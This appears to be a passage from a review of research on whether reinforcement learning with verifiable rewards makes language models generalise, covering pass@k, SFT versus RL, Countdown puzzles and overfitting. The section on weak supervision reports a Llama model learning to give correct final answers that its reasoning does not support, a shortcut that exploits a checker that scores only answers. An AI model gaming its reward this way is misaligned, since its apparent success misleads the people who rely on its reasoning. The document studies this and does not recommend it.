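Both papers measure how well their methods find good molecules, but not whether the model gives unseen molecules the right probability. A method that deliberately favours high-reward regions could make those probabilities less accurate.

In *Evolution guided generative flow networks*, Ikram, Pan and Liu (2025) kept a population of five networks, copied and mixed the parameters of the most successful ones, and added random changes. A separate GFlowNet trained on both its own samples and a replay store of objects built by these networks. On an antibody design task with sequences of 50 amino acids, its 100 best sequences had an average instability score of 35.95, against 39.04 for an ordinary GFlowNet (lower is better), and were more varied. Each training step took about 35 per cent longer in a timing test on small molecules.

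Ikram and colleagues also measured distribution error on a five-dimensional grid of 3.2 million cells. As they lowered the reward outside the good regions from 0.001 to 0.00001, their method's advantage over the ordinary GFlowNet grew in both distribution error and the number of good regions found. At about 36 reward evaluations per step, 2,500 steps can cover less than 3 per cent of the cells, so a low error would require some generalisation. But they did not report error on unvisited cells separately, and the improvement could have come from finding more of the good regions.

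## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning solve problems unlike those they practised?

Language models trained on problems with checkable answers are now the largest case of learning from sparse reward in a combinatorial space. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes an answer to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks it against a known solution or a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. RLVR was the main cause of the advance in reasoning that began with models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

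A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed training answers of up to 8,192 tokens and sampled eight answers per problem. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a typical size, there are about $10^{42{,}400}$ possible sequences of that length, compared with $10^{65}$ possible peptides of 50 amino acids. The model receives one bit of feedback for each sequence it tries.

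A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem. If a group of answers has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes answers with positive advantage more probable and the others less. When every answer in the group fails, or every answer succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a useful group 99 per cent of the time. A problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts does so 0.8 per cent of the time.

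An untrained network would almost never produce a correct answer. RLVR works because it starts from a model that has been pretrained on a huge amount of text and can already solve some problems. Where pretraining covers a field poorly, exploration again limits learning. For example, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, raised the success rate in the rare programming language Q from 5.0 to 26.3 per cent by adding worked examples to prompts early in training.

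Pretraining also makes results harder to interpret. When a CoinRun agent trained from scratch succeeds on a new level, its success comes from its training levels and its network's biases. But a language model's correct answer may come from pretraining, RL or both, so experimenters need to compare the model with its base model (the same model before RL).

### New card values and new directions

The main alternative to RLVR is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used each method to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images, then compared how well the trained models handled changed rules.

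In Chu and colleagues' card game, the model combines four cards by arithmetic to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the current rule. In a navigation task, the model gave its moves as compass directions in training and as turns such as "slightly left" in the test. Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance alone, switching from black to red suits or from New York to other cities.

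Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. For the changed versions, the table gives the percentage of single steps that were correct in the rows on directions, and the percentage of tasks completed in the other rows.

| Change | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
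| Directions, scenes given as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, scenes given as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved the model in every row, while SFT made it worse. But the gain on new card values was small, and the model still failed at least 85 per cent of those puzzles. RL also let the model revise an answer after feedback from the checker. With ten checked attempts per puzzle, RL added 5.99 points under the new card values, compared with 0.48 with one attempt. Much of the transfer in the card game may therefore depend on learning to correct mistakes.

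In Chu and colleagues' experiments, every RL run without initial SFT failed, because the base model gave rambling answers that the checker could not score. RL also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model that SFT had already overfitted.

The results of SFT also depend on the answers the model learns to imitate. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training data for the cause of the difference, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL. Chu and colleagues' title is therefore too general, although their experiments are good evidence that narrow SFT can destroy an ability that RL preserves.

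### One attempt or hundreds

Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Average accuracy cannot show this, because a base model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts scores almost the same on it as a model that never does. They therefore used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, as in the earlier calculation for rare rewarded objects. Experimenters estimate this chance by drawing $n \ge k$ answers, counting the $c$ correct ones and computing $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

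Yue and colleagues compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The trend was the same on programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

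An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent, and RL changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 per cent. Average accuracy then rises from 16 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from almost 100 to about 51 per cent.

Similarly, as training continued, pass@1 on the training problems themselves rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. The fall cannot be a failure to generalise, because the model had practised these problems. RL had concentrated probability on some successful answers at the expense of others. The objective in standard RL, unlike that in GFlowNet training, does not require the model to preserve that variety.

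With a large $k$, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid solution for five of six problems. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

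The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own typical answers, which suggests that RL had not introduced an unfamiliar style of reasoning. But this comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem.

Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. All six tested left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, and making the trained model's output as random as the base model's did not close the gap. Adding a penalty for departing from the base model barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower. Distillation from a stronger model, however, raised pass@k above the base model's at every $k$ tested.

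Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes existing abilities easier to sample without adding new ones, but they leave open whether larger-scale RL, better exploration or multi-turn interaction with an environment would change this result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that RL can add new reasoning abilities when training follows a curriculum.

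However, "existing ability" is hard to define. A language model gives every possible sequence some probability, so in a trivial sense it can already produce any correct proof. A claim about existing ability is therefore only meaningful for a stated number of attempts. If RL on some problems raises the success rate on an unpractised problem from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the model has generalised in a very useful way, even if someone calls the change reweighting.

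The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can become more reliable on unfamiliar problems and still stop finding some solutions that it used to find only rarely. Chu and colleagues measured performance under new rules with a few attempts, while Yue and colleagues measured how many problems a model can solve given many attempts.

### Countdown puzzles

With real mathematics problems, it is hard to know what a model has already seen. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, whose solutions they could classify completely. The model has to combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, one solution is $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$.

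Replacing the numbers with letters turns a solution into a pattern, here $A \times B \times C + D$. After merging equivalent expressions, Park and colleagues counted 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six. A few simple patterns dominated an existing dataset, so they built one that covers all the three- and four-number patterns much more evenly.

They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers only. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1 and a correct solution a further 0.9. These are the results for the smallest model, in per cent:

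| Numbers in the puzzle | Base model, pass@32 | After RL, pass@32 | After RL, average accuracy | After RL, all 32 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 42 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 4 (trained) | 0 | 93 | 82 | 60 |
| 5 (new) | 2 | 68 | 36 | 13 |
| 6 (new) | 1 | 41 | 10 | 0 |

The model clearly generalised to larger instances, but its reliability fell much faster than pass@32 did. The 7-billion-parameter model did only a little better, with a pass@32 of 75 per cent on five numbers and 45 per cent on six. Park and colleagues left out unstable training runs, so these figures cover only the stable ones. Varying the targets between 1 and 99 may have helped, since the models in an earlier section that trained only on a target of 24 struggled when it changed to 42.

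These results do not refute Yue and colleagues. The base model behaved much like a random guesser, and Countdown has few enough candidate solutions for guessing to succeed eventually. If all five-number puzzles were equally hard for the base model, its pass@32 of 2 per cent would imply a 68 per cent chance of solving a puzzle within about 1,800 attempts.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues kept the puzzle size fixed and removed $A/B + C$ and 14 related four-number patterns from training. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each test puzzle. Before RL, the model used the withheld patterns correctly 513 times in total on the puzzles designed for them. After RL on the other patterns, it did so 30,934 times, in about 20 per cent of its answers to these puzzles. The base model had never used three of the patterns correctly in about 10,000 attempts at each. After RL, the model used them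 correctly 21, 438 and 619 times. This is better evidence of new combinations than the results on larger puzzles, but the base model could already write every withheld pattern and mainly lacked the ability to tell when one would work. A puzzle may also have solutions of other kinds.

Patterns that split the numbers evenly, such as $(A+B)/(C-D)$, were the easiest. The hardest were those like $A/(B - C/D)$, where the model writes the division sign before the complicated part that follows. Park and colleagues attribute this to the need to plan ahead. When they had the model write every operator before both of its operands, the difference in difficulty between patterns with the complicated part first and those with it last mostly disappeared.

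Variety in training mattered, as in the games described earlier. The smallest model succeeded in one of three runs when trained on a random 30 per cent of the patterns, in two with 40 per cent, and in all three with 50 per cent. Training on three-number puzzles alone never worked, and neither did training without the hardest four-number patterns. The small models often first learned to earn the 0.1 reward for formatting, and some never improved beyond that.

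SFT did worse than RL here too, with a pass@32 of at most 33 per cent on problems with five numbers. The comparison is weak because the SFT answers contained either no reasoning or a list of randomly chosen wrong attempts.

Park and colleagues also examined an RL-trained model that writes proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Of the proofs that split into two parts, 35 per cent of those in the model's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data had most of the work in the second part, compared with 29 per cent of the model's own proofs of theorems from the same data. This fits the idea that RL favours solutions that need less planning ahead. However, the comparison does not isolate RL's effect, because it uses the SFT data as a stand-in for what the model wrote before RL.

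### Practising the parts or the whole

Park and colleagues' models practised complete puzzles, which require combining several operations. Training each operation separately would often be easier, since short tasks are simpler to set and check. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trained this way can combine the operations.

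The tasks involved data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting 4 into a list at position 2. Another practised composed tasks, in which each operation applies to the result of the one before. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

Practice on composed tasks improved performance on both composed tasks and single operations, while practice on single operations usually improved only the latter. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches and later merge their results. All the models did the individual steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of those trained on single steps soon fell to near zero as the composed task grew. Models trained on composed tasks did considerably better, though their accuracy still dropped steeply with length.

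Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step wrong independently 1 per cent of the time, it makes at least one mistake in 30 steps about 26 per cent of the time. He and colleagues also prove a bound that takes account of unfamiliar situations:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in single-step practice. As in the GFlowNet bounds, $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often a situation comes up in a composed task and its share of the practice examples. If a situation comes up once in every composed task but in only one practice example in 10,000, $C$ is at least 10,000. Even an error rate of 0.01 per cent in practice then guarantees nothing.

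He and colleagues then changed features of the tasks other than length. They trained a model on composed tasks and tested it on search trees that were more balanced or more lopsided than those in training, and on graphs with more or fewer links. It beat the base model in every case, but by a smaller margin on lopsided trees and sparse graphs.

RL taught the model to combine skills it had practised, but it taught few new skills. After learning to build search trees from single numbers, the model improved only slightly on trees of two-dimensional points, which require it to split points along a chosen dimension. Gains were also modest when familiar tasks were presented as stories about clinic appointments or space travel. The model was capable of learning the two-dimensional tasks, since training on them directly worked much better.

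In a small test on tool use, training on requests that need several calls to outside programs transferred better to single-call requests than training on single calls did to requests that need several. Supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions worked well on problems as long as those in training but much worse on longer ones, while performance declined less with reinforcement learning. This supports Chu and colleagues' result in a different setting.

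### When the training reward rises too fast

RLVR can also lead to memorisation. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on as few as eight problems, repeated many times. They recorded the saturation step, at which the training reward first reached 99 per cent of its maximum, and the gain on test problems up to that point. The table shows the results for models trained on eight mathematics problems, with gains in percentage points.

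| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 (mathematics) | Gain on SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model mastered its eight problems fastest and improved least on other problems. By the saturation step, training on eight problems had improved the Qwen models about as much as training on 2,048. CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels to generalise well, so these models must have learned most of what they used on new problems during pretraining. In another run, training a larger Qwen model on eight graph puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points.

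Saturation speed is only a rough guide to how much a model gains from training. On MATH-500, the specialised Qwen model saturated later than the general one but gained slightly less. The Llama model had also already been instruction-tuned, which may have left it less to gain.

Training models on wrong answers gives clearer evidence of memorisation. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 training problems and, for a chosen share of them, replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong one. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept improving on test problems when up to 70 per cent of the training answers were wrong, while the Llama model got worse once the share reached 50 per cent. Yet on mathematics the Llama model's training reward rose almost identically whatever the share, so it could fit false answers nearly as easily as true ones, like the networks trained on random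 labels.

The Llama model's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain the failure. The problem was often its reasoning. According to another language model used as a judge, many of its correct answers did not follow from the reasoning above them. The checker rewards a correct answer whether or not the reasoning supports it, so the model could learn a substitute for sound reasoning, much as CoinRun agents learned to head for the end of the level, where the coin always lay, instead of seeking the coin.

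Rahman and colleagues then tried to improve a Llama model before RL by continuing its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. During RL, this model saturated more slowly and generalised when trained on eight problems, with mostly wrong answer keys, or with rewards based on a majority vote among its own answers. A version with the same extra pretraining, but fine-tuned on final solutions without the reasoning, made modest gains with the wrong answer keys and otherwise failed to generalise. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is stronger evidence for the role of prior training than the comparison between Qwen and Llama.

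Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for memorisation in the parameter changes. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Countdown. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated change in each layer with its rank-1 component, which keeps only the change's strongest direction. (This rank is unrelated to the update rank in an earlier section.) Ordinary GRPO reached much higher training rewards than this restricted version, but its test accuracy was only marginally better.

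Ye and colleagues conclude that part of the reward gained in ordinary training is overfitting, and suggest that this could explain why base models catch up at large $k$. The evidence is indirect, since repeatedly discarding most of an update disturbs training in other ways. Removing the discarded part also lowered most of the models' scores on safety, general knowledge and following instructions, so it was not just noise.

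### Better mathematics from chat prompts

If RL mainly draws on abilities from pretraining, practice in one field might improve performance in another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5,000 prompts per run. One run used mathematics problems and a program that checked the answers. Another used open-ended chat prompts and a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

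| Test | Base model | RL on mathematics | RL on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, except on the hard competition problems. Mathematics training also made the model better at conversation, but still far worse than the model trained on chat.

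Better formatting explains little of the gain on MATH500, because only 1.8 per cent of the base model's answers combined correct reasoning with a badly formatted result. The chat result shows that a large gain in mathematics is weak evidence that the model learned that mathematics during RL. The model may still have received some information about correctness in the chat training, because the reward model may have learned to score sound reasoning higher.

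Both trained models also beat the base model in pass@k on 90 AIME problems at every $k$ up to 32. Yue and colleagues often found that the base model overtook the trained model only at larger $k$, so this result narrows the disagreement but does not settle it.

### Open problems in mathematics

Frontier models are far more capable than the small models in these experiments. In 2026 they proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. No training set contained those proofs, so the models can solve problems whose answers they never saw.

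It is much less clear how much of this ability comes from RL. Frontier systems also benefit from larger pretraining runs, fine-tuning on worked solutions, long chains of reasoning and many attempts at the same problem. To isolate RL's contribution, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after RL, with the same tools and number of attempts.

A proof checker also makes pass@k a practical measure of success, because it can discard every failed attempt. Suppose that RL raises the chance of finding a particular proof from one in a billion per attempt to one in ten thousand. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof rises from 0.001 to 63 per cent. The base model would eventually find the proof too, but it would need a billion attempts on average, which is too many to be practical.
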